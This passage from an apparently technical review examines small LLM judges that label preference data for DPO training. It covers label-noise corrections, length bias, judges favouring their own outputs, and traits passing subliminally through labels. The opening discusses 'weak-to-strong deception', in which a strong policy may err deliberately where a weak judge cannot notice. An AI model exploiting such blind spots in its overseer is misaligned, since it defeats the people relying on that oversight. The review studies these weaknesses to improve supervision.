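The researchers call this "weak-to-strong deception" and raise the possibility that the strong model makes mistakes deliberately. The arithmetic above gives a simpler explanation. Where the judge can't recognise harm, its labels don't discourage it, so the other goal determines the policy's behaviour. Either way, the result is worrying because checking the policy with the same weak judge wouldn't reveal the problem.

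### Robust DPO and its flip rate

If the errors are random and the developer knows how common they are, it is possible to correct for them. Write $\mathcal{L}(y_w, y_l)$ for the DPO loss under the label as given and $\mathcal{L}(y_l, y_w)$ for the loss under the opposite label. Chowdhury and colleagues' robust DPO uses

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{robust}} = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\mathcal{L}(y_w, y_l) - \varepsilon\,\mathcal{L}(y_l, y_w)}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

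This equals the DPO loss on the correct labels when averaged over random flips at rate $\varepsilon$. The terms for the opposite label cancel, and the remaining coefficient is $((1-\varepsilon)^2 - \varepsilon^2)/(1-2\varepsilon)$, which equals 1.

An older variant, conservative DPO, adds the second term instead of subtracting it and doesn't divide by $1-2\varepsilon$, so its loss has the same form as CREAM's. This limits the harm from wrong labels but also weakens the training signal from correct ones.

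Compared with plain DPO, robust DPO adds $\varepsilon/(1-2\varepsilon)$ to the gradient weight of every pair, and conservative DPO subtracts $\varepsilon$. The table uses the pair from the start of this reference, whose implicit rewards differ by 0.3 in the right direction, and a flip rate of 20%.

| Loss | Weight if the label is correct | Weight if it is reversed | Average push toward the better response |
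|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.426 | 0.574 | 0.226 |
| Conservative DPO | 0.226 | 0.374 | 0.106 |
| Robust DPO | 0.759 | 0.908 | 0.426 |

On average, robust DPO pushes the policy as DPO would with clean labels. But each reversed label also pushes harder in the wrong direction, so the method needs enough pairs for these errors to cancel. The weight on a pair also never falls below $\varepsilon/(1-2\varepsilon)$, or 0.33 here, however well the policy has learned it, so with repeated passes over the same data, the policy keeps moving toward every label, including the wrong ones.

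Chowdhury and colleagues tested robust DPO on a task where GPT-2 Large continues film reviews and a sentiment classifier rewards positive ones. They kept only pairs with a clear difference in reward and reversed 40% of the labels at random. After 1,000 steps, plain DPO earned an average reward of 0.88, conservative DPO 0.83 and robust DPO 0.99, the same as DPO with clean labels. These are ideal conditions for robust DPO, because the errors were random and the researchers had set the flip rate themselves.

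With a real judge, the flip rate is unknown. Chowdhury and colleagues suggest tuning it by cross-validation. Another option is to use the rate at which the judge disagrees with people, but that overstates the judge's error rate when the people make mistakes too. With OPT-125M's labels, robust DPO would add 1.86 to every weight if the flip rate were set to the disagreement rate of 39.4%, but 0.69 if it were set to the estimated error rate of 29%.

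A single flip rate also poorly describes a judge that errs mostly on close pairs, and it describes systematic errors even less well. In the pair where a length bonus makes the worse response win 62% of the time, robust DPO with a flip rate of 20% treats the 62% as a 70% preference weakened by noise. The learned gap in favour of the worse response then grows from 0.5 to 0.87, and the shift in its odds grows from 148-fold to about 5,800-fold.

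### Finding the wrong labels during training

Several newer losses try to work out which labels are wrong instead of assuming one flip rate for all of them. CompassDPO, which Liu and colleagues called wDPO in an earlier version, uses the policy's own implicit rewards:

1. For the first 30% of training, leave the labels alone.
2. After that, find the few pairs in each batch whose labels the policy contradicts most strongly, and mix the loss for the opposite label into theirs. The average mixing weight across a batch can't exceed 0.3.
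3. Pull the highest losses in each batch down toward the 70th percentile, so that a few pairs can't dominate the update.

They tested it on safety labels from the PKU-SafeRLHF dataset, with Pythia-2.8B as the policy and GPT-4.1 mini judging the results. The comparison includes Dr.DPO, a method from *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* (2024) that optimises a cautious objective to guard against outlying pairs. The untrained model's win rate was 40.2%, and the last column shows how much of each method's improvement on that figure remained when labels were flipped at random.

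| Loss | Win rate, no added flips | Win rate, 30% of labels flipped | Share of gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 44.2% | 41.8% | 40% |
| Conservative DPO | 45.3% | 42.7% | 50% |
| Robust DPO | 46.5% | 43.0% | 44% |
| Dr.DPO | 57.4% | 52.9% | 74% |
| CompassDPO | 59.9% | 55.1% | 76% |

CompassDPO did best at every noise level, but it was already almost 16 points ahead of DPO with no added noise. The original labels may contain errors that it handles well, or its loss function may suit this task. Flipping labels lowered CompassDPO's score by more points than DPO's (4.8 against 2.4), because DPO's score was so low to begin with.

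*Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu, 2026) gives each pair a reliability weight $w$ between 0 and 1, where 1 keeps the label as given and 0 reverses it. The method estimates these weights while training the policy. A penalty keeps $w$ at exactly 1 for every label that matches the model's own ranking of the pair. In simulations, the method had a lower average error than plain DPO, corrections based on a flip rate and other recent robust methods. The proof that it finds the reversed labels assumes that the initial model points in the correct direction.

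CompassDPO depends on much the same condition, which a length-biased judge could violate. The policy would learn to prefer longer responses early in training. The labels that most contradicted this preference would then often be those where the judge had correctly chosen the shorter response, so the correction would reverse good labels.

Extra caution can also reduce performance when the labels are good. *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) trains a model to turn instructions from health workers, such as a preference for midday calls, into reward functions. The most cautious of three settings earned an average reward of 499 with heavy noise, against 400 for plain DPO, but 781 with clean labels, against 877 for DPO. The milder settings beat DPO in both cases but fell slightly behind it at a moderate noise level.

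All of these methods treat a pair as a unit, but a response can be good apart from one false sentence. *PORT* (2026) reweights individual tokens for this reason.

### Subtracting the bonus for length

To correct a systematic error, a developer has to know which feature it follows. For length, the usual remedy is R-DPO, which adds a length term to the margin inside the DPO loss:

$$-\log \sigma\big(m + \alpha\,(|y_w| - |y_l|)\big)$$

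Here $m$ is the usual difference in implicit rewards and $|y|$ is the length of a response. If the judge gives a bonus of $\alpha$ per token, the added term accounts for it, and the policy only has to learn the rest. Suppose the longer response in the earlier example has 100 extra tokens. With $\alpha = 0.015$, the term accounts for the whole bonus of 1.5, and the learned gap goes from +0.5 back to the true −1. With $\alpha = 0.03$, which is too large, the gap becomes −2.5, and the policy would also prefer the shorter of two equally good responses.

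*BA-DPO* found this kind of overshoot. R-DPO removed 77–89% of the extra length DPO had added, but its implicit reward predicted annotators' choices slightly less accurately on pairs that differed in length than on other pairs. *BA-DPO* interprets this as a learned preference for shorter responses. Group-DRO, which is designed to handle disagreement between annotators, had no effect because annotators who share a bias don't disagree about it. It would presumably also have no effect with several small judges that all favour long responses.

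By contrast, R-DPO barely shortened responses in *Debiasing Online Preference Learning via Preference Feature Preservation* (2025), which trained the model in rounds. R-DPO reduced the average length from 1,709 to 1,613, and subtracting a length penalty from the reward instead reduced it to 1,689. Each new round of labels may have reintroduced the bias.

Developers can also limit length differences in the data. In a very small study with 32 prompts, *Grounding Language Models in Speech Does Not Fix "AI Flavor"* (2026), the researchers sent a pair to the judge only if the two responses differed by at most 100 characters. This filter doesn't require estimating how much length affects the judge's preferences, but it discards pairs and doesn't control for other features.

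Length is only one of those features, and it's the easiest to measure. Adjusting the loss for length, as Curci and colleagues did, doesn't remove the formatting clues in their data. *Reward Bias Substitution* argues that correcting one bias tends to push training toward others. The correction for length can also be incomplete. In 11 of the 12 settings where Park and colleagues used a length penalty, length still explained 19–37% of the variation in implicit reward across the policy's own responses.

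## Judges that favour their own outputs and their own model family

Judges may also favour responses that closely resemble what they would have written. This resemblance is much harder to measure than the number of words in a response.

*Self-preference* is a judge's tendency to rate its own outputs above equally good outputs from others. *Family affinity* is the same tendency toward outputs from models that share the judge's base model, training data or developer. Both are hard to measure because the favoured outputs may actually be better. For example, a judge that prefers its own answers 80% of the time isn't biased if they are better 80% of the time.

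### Separating the bias from quality

One approach is to compare the judge's verdicts with human verdicts on the same pairs. Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, define the bias as

$$P(\text{judge picks its own} \mid \text{people pick the judge's}) - P(\text{judge picks the other} \mid \text{people pick the other})$$

Of eight models tested on Chatbot Arena, a collection of conversations in which users compare two chatbots' responses, GPT-4 had the highest self-preference bias. It agreed with people on 94.5% of the pairs where they preferred its response, but on only 42.5% of the pairs where they preferred the other one, which gives a bias of 0.52. Three older open models had negative scores, meaning that they underrated their own responses.

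The figure for GPT-4 is weaker evidence of bias than it seems, because people preferred its response in 88% of these pairs. Suppose they picked the worse response by mistake in a random 10% of pairs. GPT-4's response would then be better in 97% of pairs. A judge that never made a mistake would agree with people on 99.7% of the pairs where they chose GPT-4's response and on 22% of the rest, so its measured bias would be 0.78.

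*LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) measured self-preference without human ratings. GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 7B summarised news articles, then compared their own summaries with the other models'. If two judges responded only to quality, the preference each gave its own summaries over the other's should add up to 1, but the sum was higher for every pair of judges.

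This isn't proof of bias either, because unbiased judges can produce the same result if they differ in accuracy. If GPT-4's summaries are better than GPT-3.5's 80% of the time, an accurate GPT-4 would prefer its own 80% of the time, while a GPT-3.5 that is nearly guessing might prefer its own 45% of the time. The two rates would sum to 1.25 without any favouritism. The judges did differ in reliability, since swapping the order of the summaries reversed GPT-4's choice in 25% of cases, GPT-3.5's in 58% and Llama 2's in 89%.

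### Does the judge prefer itself because it is right?

Questions with known answers make it possible to check whether a judge that prefers its own answer is right. In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) had 11 judges compare their own answers with those of seven other models on maths, factual and coding questions. They then looked at pairs in which exactly one answer was right. Qwen2.5-72B's preference for its own maths answers was mostly legitimate, since the answers it preferred were correct 96.6% of the time.

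When the judge's own answer was wrong and the other answer was right, it still chose its own 86% of the time. Chen and colleagues call this harmful self-preference, and found that stronger models tended to show more of it on the questions they got wrong.

A judge that can't solve a problem may also be bad at recognising the solution, whoever wrote it. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, added a control for this. For each question on which the judge $J$ gave the worse answer $o_J$, they found another model $K$ whose answer $o_K$ was also worse than the reference answer $o_R$. They then measured

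$$\Delta s_J = s_J(o_J, o_R) - s_J(o_K, o_R)$$

where $s_J$ is the probability that the judge votes for the worse answer. Only the excess for its own answers counts as self-preference. The table shows the results for Qwen 2.5 judges on AlpacaEval, a set of general instructions, with a majority vote of three other models deciding which response was worse.

| Judge size | Votes for its own worse response | Votes for other models' worse responses | Difference |
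|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 49.8% | 50.0% | −0.2 |
| 1.5B | 48.7% | 49.1% | −0.4 |
| 3B | 41.4% | 43.7% | −2.3 |
| 7B | 37.6% | 32.7% | +4.9 |
| 14B | 24.9% | 15.7% | +9.2 |
| 32B | 22.3% | 10.4% | +11.9 |

The smallest judges often pick their own bad responses, but only because they are close to guessing. The larger judges make fewer mistakes, but a larger share of those mistakes favour their own responses. Gemma 2 9B had an excess of 22.9 points, so size isn't the only factor.

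Across four sets of earlier experiments, Roytburg and colleagues attribute 89.6% of measured self-preference to the judge's uncertainty. In their rerun of the summary experiments, GPT-4 voted for its own worse summaries 18 to 23 points less often than for other models' worse summaries. The control may remove too much. If some of the other models belong to the judge's family, subtracting the votes they received also removes any preference the judge has for that family as a whole.

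It is unclear whether asking the judge to reason first reduces harmful self-preference. Chen and colleagues found that it did, but the results with the control were inconsistent, and Qwen judges seemed to favour their own outputs more.

### Recognition or familiarity

A judge could favour its own text because it recognises the text as its own, or because the text is the kind it would produce. Panickssery and colleagues tested the first explanation. GPT-4 picked out its own summaries with 73.5% accuracy, whereas Llama 2 7B could tell its summaries from human ones but not from those of the stronger models. After fine-tuning on comparisons from 500 articles, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 exceeded 90% accuracy. The models that recognised their own summaries best also preferred them most.

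When the researchers swapped the labels showing who wrote each summary in one set, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 preferred whichever summary carried their own name. Swapping the labels had no clear effect with the other set of summaries or with Llama 2.

Wataoka and colleagues suggest that judges favour their own outputs because they find that text more predictable. They measured each response's *perplexity*, which is low when the judge assigns the text a high probability. Most of the open judges they tested preferred low-perplexity responses more strongly than people did. Among responses with similar perplexity, most judges showed little additional preference for their own.

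Familiarity may not fully explain self-preference. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) studies judges that check responses against written criteria, and measures self-preference as a ratio where 1 means none. Among the quarter of responses with the lowest perplexity, the ratio was still 1.48 on coding problems, but only 1.03 on health questions. The coding ratio was 1.88 for outputs that the judge correctly identified as its own.

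If the policy writes both responses during training and a different model judges them, the judge has no output of its own to recognise, but it can still prefer the response it finds more familiar.

### Relatives of the judge

In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied how a judge evaluates a model trained on text from that judge or a related model. They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer 30,000 prompts, and fine-tuned copies of two smaller models on each set of answers. The three large models then compared the fine-tuned models.

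The preference leakage score measures how much more each of two judges favours its own student than the other judge does. Suppose GPT-4o gives its student a win rate of 62% and Gemini gives the same student 38%. GPT-4o's rating is 24% above their average of 50%. If Gemini favours its own student by the same amount, the score for the pair is 24%.

The table shows the scores for Mistral 7B students of GPT-4o and Gemini under three kinds of relatedness: same model, inheritance, and same model family.

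| Relation between the judge and the model that wrote the training text | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| The writer had learned from the judge's outputs | 19.3–22.3% |
| Same family and series, such as GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo | 8.9% |
| Same family, older series, such as GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2.8% |

A shared developer therefore seems to matter much less than shared text. The choice of judges also matters. The score for GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 was close to zero, possibly because those two judges rate similar writing highly.

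The judges identified their own students' responses with accuracy around or below chance, but a small classifier could tell the three students apart 82.4% of the time. In a later test, rewriting the responses to remove stylistic features lowered the GPT–Gemini score from 17.5% to 9.0%. Much of the leakage therefore seems to come from style, which a judge can favour without identifying which model wrote the response.

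Nearly all of this evidence concerns judges that evaluate finished models. Li and colleagues also ran one experiment on training labels. They fine-tuned the student on human-written text, then used DPO with each judge's verdicts on sampled pairs of responses. The leakage score was 5.2%. This is weak evidence that a student learns preferences specific to its judge, because it comes from one pair of judges and because putting a few of the judges' responses in the prompt, without any training, gave a score of −2.7%.

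### How a policy drifts toward its judge

A simple model shows how a taste for familiar text would affect training. Suppose the judge's score is the true quality $q$ plus a small bonus for text that the judge finds probable:

$$r(x,y) = q(x,y) + \lambda \log \pi_J(y \mid x)$$

Here $\pi_J$ is the distribution of responses that the judge itself would write, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the bonus. Putting this score into the formula for the optimal policy gives

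$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\; e^{q(x,y)/\beta}\; \pi_J(y \mid x)^{\lambda/\beta}$$

The last factor pulls the policy toward the judge's own writing, even though the judge contributes no text to the training data.

Take a prompt with two equally good answers of the same length, one in plain paragraphs and one with bullet points. The policy starts out using bullet points 20% of the time, and the judge would use them 80% of the time. With $\beta = 0.1$, the results are:

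| $\lambda$ | How often the judge prefers the bullet points | Policy's use of bullet points at the optimum |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 20% |
| 0.05 | 51.7% | 33% |
| 0.1 | 53.5% | 50% |
| 0.2 | 56.9% | 80% |
| 0.3 | 60.2% | 94% |

A preference of 53.5% to 46.5% would be hard to notice in a few hundred verdicts, but it is enough to change the policy's style substantially. With $\lambda = 0.3$, the policy even uses bullet points more often than the judge would. Training usually ends well before the optimum, so the real shift should be smaller.

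If the judge is a copy of the starting policy, as in self-rewarding loops, the bonus only strengthens the policy's existing tendencies. With a much smaller judge, the policy would drift toward text that a weaker model can easily predict. This could mean plainer vocabulary and more stock phrases, though that is a guess. Tao and Li's check for copying was too indirect to rule out such drift.

The risk is more obvious with fixed pairs of responses from several models. If a Qwen judge compares a Qwen response with a Llama response, its bias toward its own family raises the Qwen response's score regardless of content. The policy can then learn to imitate Qwen's style rather than to produce better responses. Sampling both responses from the policy avoids comparing model families directly, but the judge still favours text that is familiar to it.

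### Similar models make similar mistakes

A related judge may also share the policy's errors. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measure this with a statistic called CAPA, which adjusts the agreement between two models for the agreement expected by chance:

$$\kappa_p = \frac{c_{\mathrm{obs}} - c_{\mathrm{exp}}}{1 - c_{\mathrm{exp}}}$$

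On multiple-choice questions, $c_{\mathrm{obs}}$ is the average probability that the two models give the same answer. $c_{\mathrm{exp}}$ is the agreement expected if they had their actual accuracies but erred independently. Two models that are each right on 80% of four-option questions would both be right on 64% and would give the same wrong answer on about 1.3%, so they would agree on 65.3% by chance. If they actually agree on 80%, $\kappa_p$ is about 0.42.

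Goel and colleagues had nine judges mark free-text answers from a range of models as right or wrong, without an answer key. Every judge gave higher marks to models more similar to it. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers correct and 67% of Llama 3.1 70B's, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version of the questions (51% against 41%).

After the researchers controlled for accuracy, the correlation between similarity and marks was 0.60–0.65 for judges with 7 to 27 billion parameters and 0.35–0.45 for those with 32 to 72 billion. This seems to contradict Roytburg and colleagues' Qwen results, where larger judges favoured themselves more, but the tasks differ. Even without a preference for its own style, a judge with no answer key will mark a wrong answer correct if it would have given the same answer, and weaker judges give more wrong answers.

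Shared mistakes also limit what a policy can learn from a judge's labels. Suppose a policy and a judge are each right on 70% of questions. If they give the same wrong answers to the same questions, the judge's labels never correct the policy. If their errors are independent, the judge is right and the policy wrong on 21% of all questions. Choosing the right answer whenever either model gives it would therefore raise accuracy to 91%. In practice, the policy has no guide to which model is right, and the judge is wrong and the policy right on another 21% of questions.

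Goel and colleagues tested this idea with the weak-to-strong method, in which a large model learns from a small one's answers. Across 12 pairs of models, the large model gained more on tasks where its answers differed more from its supervisor's. They also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes, so supervisors that make different mistakes from the models they train may be getting harder to find.

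These labels were answers to questions, not preferences between responses. The result should apply best to judging factual accuracy or reasoning, where the judge's verdict depends on knowing the answer.

### When a shared lineage helps

Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, reach the seemingly opposite conclusion that a reward model should come from the same lineage as the policy. They built a harder benchmark for reward models and then used reward models to train policies with PPO. They report that performance can fall significantly when the lineages differ, so a developer who simply picks the reward model with the highest benchmark score may end up with a worse policy.

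Both findings could be true because the two papers measure different things. Goel and colleagues measure similarity by which questions two models get wrong, whereas Malik and colleagues define lineage by which model the reward model was built from. Models from unrelated developers can make many of the same mistakes, and copies of one base model can learn different judgments when trained on different labels.

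The judge also has a different job in the two settings. In the weak-to-strong experiments, the supervisor is useful because it knows things that the large model doesn't. In reinforcement learning, the reward model has to keep scoring new text from the policy, and it may find that text more familiar and score it more reliably if it was built on the policy's own base. Razin and colleagues found that accuracy on the policy's own responses matters more than accuracy on a standard test set, which is consistent with this explanation. But nobody has shown that this is why a shared lineage helped.

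If the explanation is right, a developer could get both benefits by using labels from a judge in another family to train a reward model built on the policy's base model. The labels would supply different knowledge, and the reward model would be suited to the policy's text.

Whether the judge and the policy share a model family should matter less for DPO on fixed pairs, because the judge never labels the policy's new responses. In that setting, labels from Afzali and colleagues' small judges worked about as well as human labels, even when the judges came from a different family than the policy.

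It's also unclear how far the advice applies to small judges. Qwen 2.5 0.5B and Qwen 2.5 7B share a developer and much of their training data but have different weights. Malik and colleagues found that even different post-trained versions within one lineage gave reward models different strengths, so testing a judge is much more informative than knowing its family.

### Traits that pass through labels

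A shared base could also let a judge pass on traits through data that seems unrelated to them. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported *subliminal learning*, in which a model with some trait, such as a liking for a particular animal, writes sequences of numbers, and a second model fine-tuned on those numbers acquires the trait. The effect was stronger when both models had the same architecture.

A judge that only labels pairs has far less room to pass anything on, since each label is a single bit. Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, tested whether one bit is enough:

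1. A neutral copy of Qwen 2.5 7B writes five continuations of a number sequence.
2. A second copy, acting as judge, computes each continuation's log-probability twice, once with an instruction that it loves cats and once with a neutral instruction.
3. The continuation whose log-probability rises most under the cat instruction becomes the chosen response, and the one with the smallest rise (or largest fall) becomes the rejected one.
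4. DPO trains the neutral copy on these pairs. Another copy trains on the same pairs with the labels reversed.

They then asked both trained models, in 50 different wordings, to name their favourite animal from a list. They did the same for lions and pandas, and also tried judges that gave ordinary written verdicts. The table shows how often the normally trained model gave the target animal a higher probability than the model trained on reversed labels did. With no transfer, the figure should average 50%.

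| How the judge chose | Cat | Lion | Panda |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in log-probabilities | 82% | 96% | 52% |
| Verdict from a model instructed to love the animal | 0% | 12% | 34% |
| Verdict from a model fine-tuned to love it | 0% | 58% | 70% |

Preference labels can evidently carry a trait when the judge's log-probabilities determine them. Ordinary verdicts had no consistent effect, and several results were the opposite of what was expected. Even the extreme figures should be read with caution, because the 50 questions are variations on one question, so a chance difference between two training runs could shift the answers to all of them in the same direction.

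A second round of training strengthened the preference when the researchers used SFT, but with DPO the overall difference between the two models shrank.

Kim and Choi (2026), in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, repeated each experiment, usually 8 to 28 times, to account for chance differences. They used GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that samples several responses to a prompt and rewards each according to how its score compares with the group's. The students, Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen3 1.7B, wrote lists of numbers or made-up words. The judge was a copy of the student's base model with a preference for one animal, and the reward for each list was the log-probability the judge gave it. Each run had a paired run whose judge preferred a different animal.

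In 17 of 46 valid experiments, the student's preference moved detectably toward its judge's animal. The shifts were tiny, typically changing the relative probability of the two animals' names by about 7%, which would turn an even split into roughly 52 to 48. In several of these experiments, the animals the student actually named hardly changed.

Judges told to love an animal gave higher scores to made-up words that shared letters with the animal's name. When judges scored numbers, the choice of animal shifted their preference toward larger or smaller values, and most of these preferences remained when the judges were told to hate the animal instead. So the scores seem to reflect associations with the animal's name more than any attitude toward the animal.

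Kim and Choi detected no transfer when the judge came from the other model family. Larger judges and the student's own base model also favoured different lists. These results are reassuring for a small judge whose weights differ from the policy's, although the experiments don't directly test a judge many times smaller than a policy in the same family. Kim and Choi also report that judges that favoured rude, harsh or persuasive answers could pass those traits on to the student's answers, so the effect isn't limited to animals.

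How a developer obtains the judge's preference may matter here. An implicit-reward judge, like the ones Tao and Li trained, labels pairs by comparing how much its training changed each response's log-probability. This has the same form as Magistrali and colleagues' comparison between the cat instruction and the neutral one. If the judge and the policy share starting weights, a prompted verdict or a judge from another family seems safer. However, nobody has tested whether an implicit-reward judge passes on unintended traits in ordinary preference training.

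## Weighting labels by the judge's confidence

A hard label doesn't record how close the judge's decision was. If a small judge scores two responses 2.1 and 2.0, its label is little better than a guess, but DPO gives it the same weight as a label based on scores of 4.0 and 1.0. A developer can instead use the gap between the scores to set each label's weight.

### Four ways to treat an uncertain label

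Suppose a scalar judge scores response A one point above response B. Under Bradley–Terry, A is then better with probability $p = \sigma(1)$, or about 0.73. The developer can:

- keep the pair and train on the hard label
- drop the pair, along with every other pair where $p$ is below some threshold, such as 0.8
- soften the label, by mixing the loss for "A wins" with the loss for "B wins" in the proportions $p$ and $1-p$
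- weight the pair, by multiplying its loss by a number that rises with $p$

Each option pushes the policy toward A with a strength that depends on the margin $m$, the policy's implicit reward for A minus its implicit reward for B. The strength is $1-\sigma(m)$ with the hard label, $p-\sigma(m)$ with the soft label, and $(2p-1)(1-\sigma(m))$ with the hard label weighted by $2p-1$.

| Margin | Keep | Soften | Weight by $2p-1$ |
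|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| 1 | 0.27 | 0 | 0.12 |
| 2 | 0.12 | −0.15 | 0.06 |

Softening and weighting have the same effect at the start of training. Later, the soft label holds the policy at a margin of 1, while the weighted label keeps pushing it toward A, though more slowly than the hard label would. Weighting therefore protects less against a wrong label when training runs for many epochs.

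### Confidence-weighted preference optimization

Afzali and colleagues built their method around this weight:

1. Train a small judge with a scalar output on human-labelled pairs, usually 30% of the dataset.
2. Score both responses in each remaining pair, and label the higher-scoring one as preferred.
3. Turn the gap between the two scores, $s_w - s_l$, into a weight:

$$C = 2\big(\sigma(s_w - s_l) - \tfrac{1}{2}\big)$$

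4. Train the policy as usual, but multiply each pair's loss by its $C$.

Gaps of 0.1, 1 and 3 give weights of about 0.05, 0.46 and 0.91, so a pair with a gap of 3 counts about 18 times as much as one with a gap of 0.1. The multiplier works with any pairwise loss. It was tested with DPO, robust DPO, and IPO, a variant of DPO that aims for a fixed margin instead of an ever larger one.

The table shows how often a reward model scored the policy's response above the SFT model's, averaged over HH-RLHF, TL;DR and UltraFeedback. The judge was Qwen2.5-0.5B for the Qwen policy and OPT-125M for the OPT policy.

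| Policy and loss | Human labels | Judge's labels, unweighted | Judge's labels, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B, DPO | 73.7% | 74.8% | 75.6% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, IPO | 74.6% | 73.7% | 77.2% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, robust DPO | 73.5% | 74.6% | 77.3% |
| OPT-13B, DPO | 58.4% | 57.9% | 60.3% |
| OPT-13B, IPO | 58.3% | 57.9% | 61.5% |
| OPT-13B, robust DPO | 56.3% | 55.5% | 62.7% |

Weighting has the best average in every row, and it beat the unweighted labels in 16 of the 18 comparisons on single datasets. Both exceptions used DPO: Qwen on HH-RLHF (80.6% against 81.4%) and OPT on UltraFeedback (63.1% against 63.4%). For Qwen with DPO, the three kinds of label rank in the same order by GPT-4's win rates.

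The averages for DPO differ by only 1 or 2 points, and each score comes from a single training run. When the researchers split the test prompts into three parts, the standard deviation between the parts was as high as 5 points on a single dataset, not including variation between training runs.

A bigger problem is that the weighted and unweighted labels came from different judges. An implicit-reward judge like Tao and Li's produced the unweighted labels, while the scalar judge, which was about 10 points more accurate on average, produced the weighted ones. The table therefore shows the combined effect of the weights and a better judge.

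The advantage also shrank as the Qwen policies grew. On HH-RLHF, weighting beat the unweighted labels by 7.5 points for the 1.5B policy, 10.0 for 3B and 3.2 for 7B, but trailed by 0.8 for 14B. On TL;DR, its lead fell from 6.6 points to 1.2 over the same range. The OPT policies did not show this decline on HH-RLHF. Afzali and colleagues point out that a larger model starts from a better SFT baseline, which leaves less room for improvement. The gains look least certain where the judge is smallest relative to the policy.

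### Keeping only the confident labels

Afzali and colleagues also ran a cleaner test of whether the judge's confidence is useful, training policies on only the scalar judge's most confident labels. They averaged the results over the harmlessness data, the helpfulness data, and the two combined.

| Training labels | OPT-1.3B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's, most confident 30% | 70.0% | 66.9% |
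| Judge's, most confident 50% | 67.8% | 64.0% |
| Judge's, most confident 75% | 67.3% | 61.0% |
| Judge's, all | 66.7% | 60.8% |
| Human, all | 65.7% | 60.4% |

Throwing away 70% of the labels improved both policies, by 3 and 6 points. Some of the gain could come from shorter training, since five epochs on 30% of the pairs means 30% as many updates. But the scores rise steadily with the cutoff for both policies, as one would expect if more confident labels are more useful.

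Weighting appears to do better still. It averaged 72.3%, against 68.5% for the top 30%, and led in all six comparisons. The largest lead was on helpfulness with Qwen (70.8% against 58.7%). Without that result, the average lead is about 2 points.

However, the weighted and filtered policies seem to come from different batches of runs, because on HH-RLHF the human-label baseline scores much lower in the table with the filtered policies than in the table with the weighted ones. If each policy should be compared with the baseline in its own table, the comparison between weighting and filtering changes.

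| Lead over human labels on HH-RLHF | Top 30% | Weighted |
|---|---|---|
| OPT-1.3B | +3.3 | −1.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | +9.5 | +4.1 |

On this reading, filtering did better than weighting. The results are not enough to tell which is better, but weighting has the practical advantage of not needing a threshold. Keeping 40% beat keeping 30% in two of the six cases, so the best threshold varied even within these experiments.

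The claim that attracted the most attention is that a policy can do better with 20% of the human labels than with all of them. It rests on a score of 70.3% against 69.7%, a difference well within the noise. With 30% of the human labels, weighted labels beat the full set of human labels by larger margins, averaging 2.4 points for OPT-1.3B and 5.5 for Qwen2.5-7B. For OPT, however, weighted labels did 2.0 points worse on HH-RLHF, and more than half of Qwen's total lead came from the helpfulness data, where the lead was 12.3 points.

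### Cleaner labels or clearer pairs

Weighting could help by giving wrong labels less influence and by shifting training toward pairs with a clear difference in quality. The second effect would occur even if every label were correct. Suppose a dataset has equal numbers of pairs with score gaps of 0.1, 1 and 3, and the judge's probabilities are accurate.

| Score gap | Labels that are right | Share of pairs | Share of total weight |
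|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52% | 33.3% | 3.5% |
| 1 | 73% | 33.3% | 32.6% |
| 3 | 95% | 33.3% | 63.9% |

The weights raise the effective accuracy of the labels from 74% to 87%. They also nearly double the influence of the clearest pairs.

Applying the judge's weights to human labels could separate these effects. If the policy gained just as much, the gain would come from the emphasis on clear pairs. Afzali and colleagues don't report this test, but Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, did something similar with the existing labels in UltraFeedback. They trained six models, each on a random half of the data, and measured the DPO loss on pairs from the other half. They call a pair difficult if its loss is high, which means that models trained on other pairs disagree with its label or barely agree with it.

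They then compared dropping the most difficult half with two ways of repairing labels. The table shows length-adjusted win rates against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2, judged by GPT-4.

| Treatment | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| DPO on all pairs | 15.1% | 18.2% |
| Reverse labels that a strong reward model rejects | 15.4% | 19.1% |
| Soften every label to 0.6 | 15.2% | 17.7% |
| Drop the most difficult half | 27.1% | 24.9% |

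Repairing the labels did almost nothing, while dropping the difficult pairs helped a lot, which suggests that the second effect matters more, at least when the labels are already fairly good. Gao, Li and colleagues think that difficult pairs exceed the model's capacity, and they found that larger models could use more of them. On a smaller dataset, a 3B model performed best when trained on the easiest 64% of pairs, and a 14B model on the easiest 81%. This fits the finding that weighting helped larger Qwen policies less. A simpler explanation is that many difficult pairs are near-ties, so a model learns little from either label.

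Their result is also encouraging for the use of small judges, because a 3B model's ranking of the pairs worked almost as well for a 7B policy as the policy's own ranking. A drawback is that the method tends to produce longer responses, possibly because the better response in many easy pairs is simply the longer one.

### The case for hard pairs

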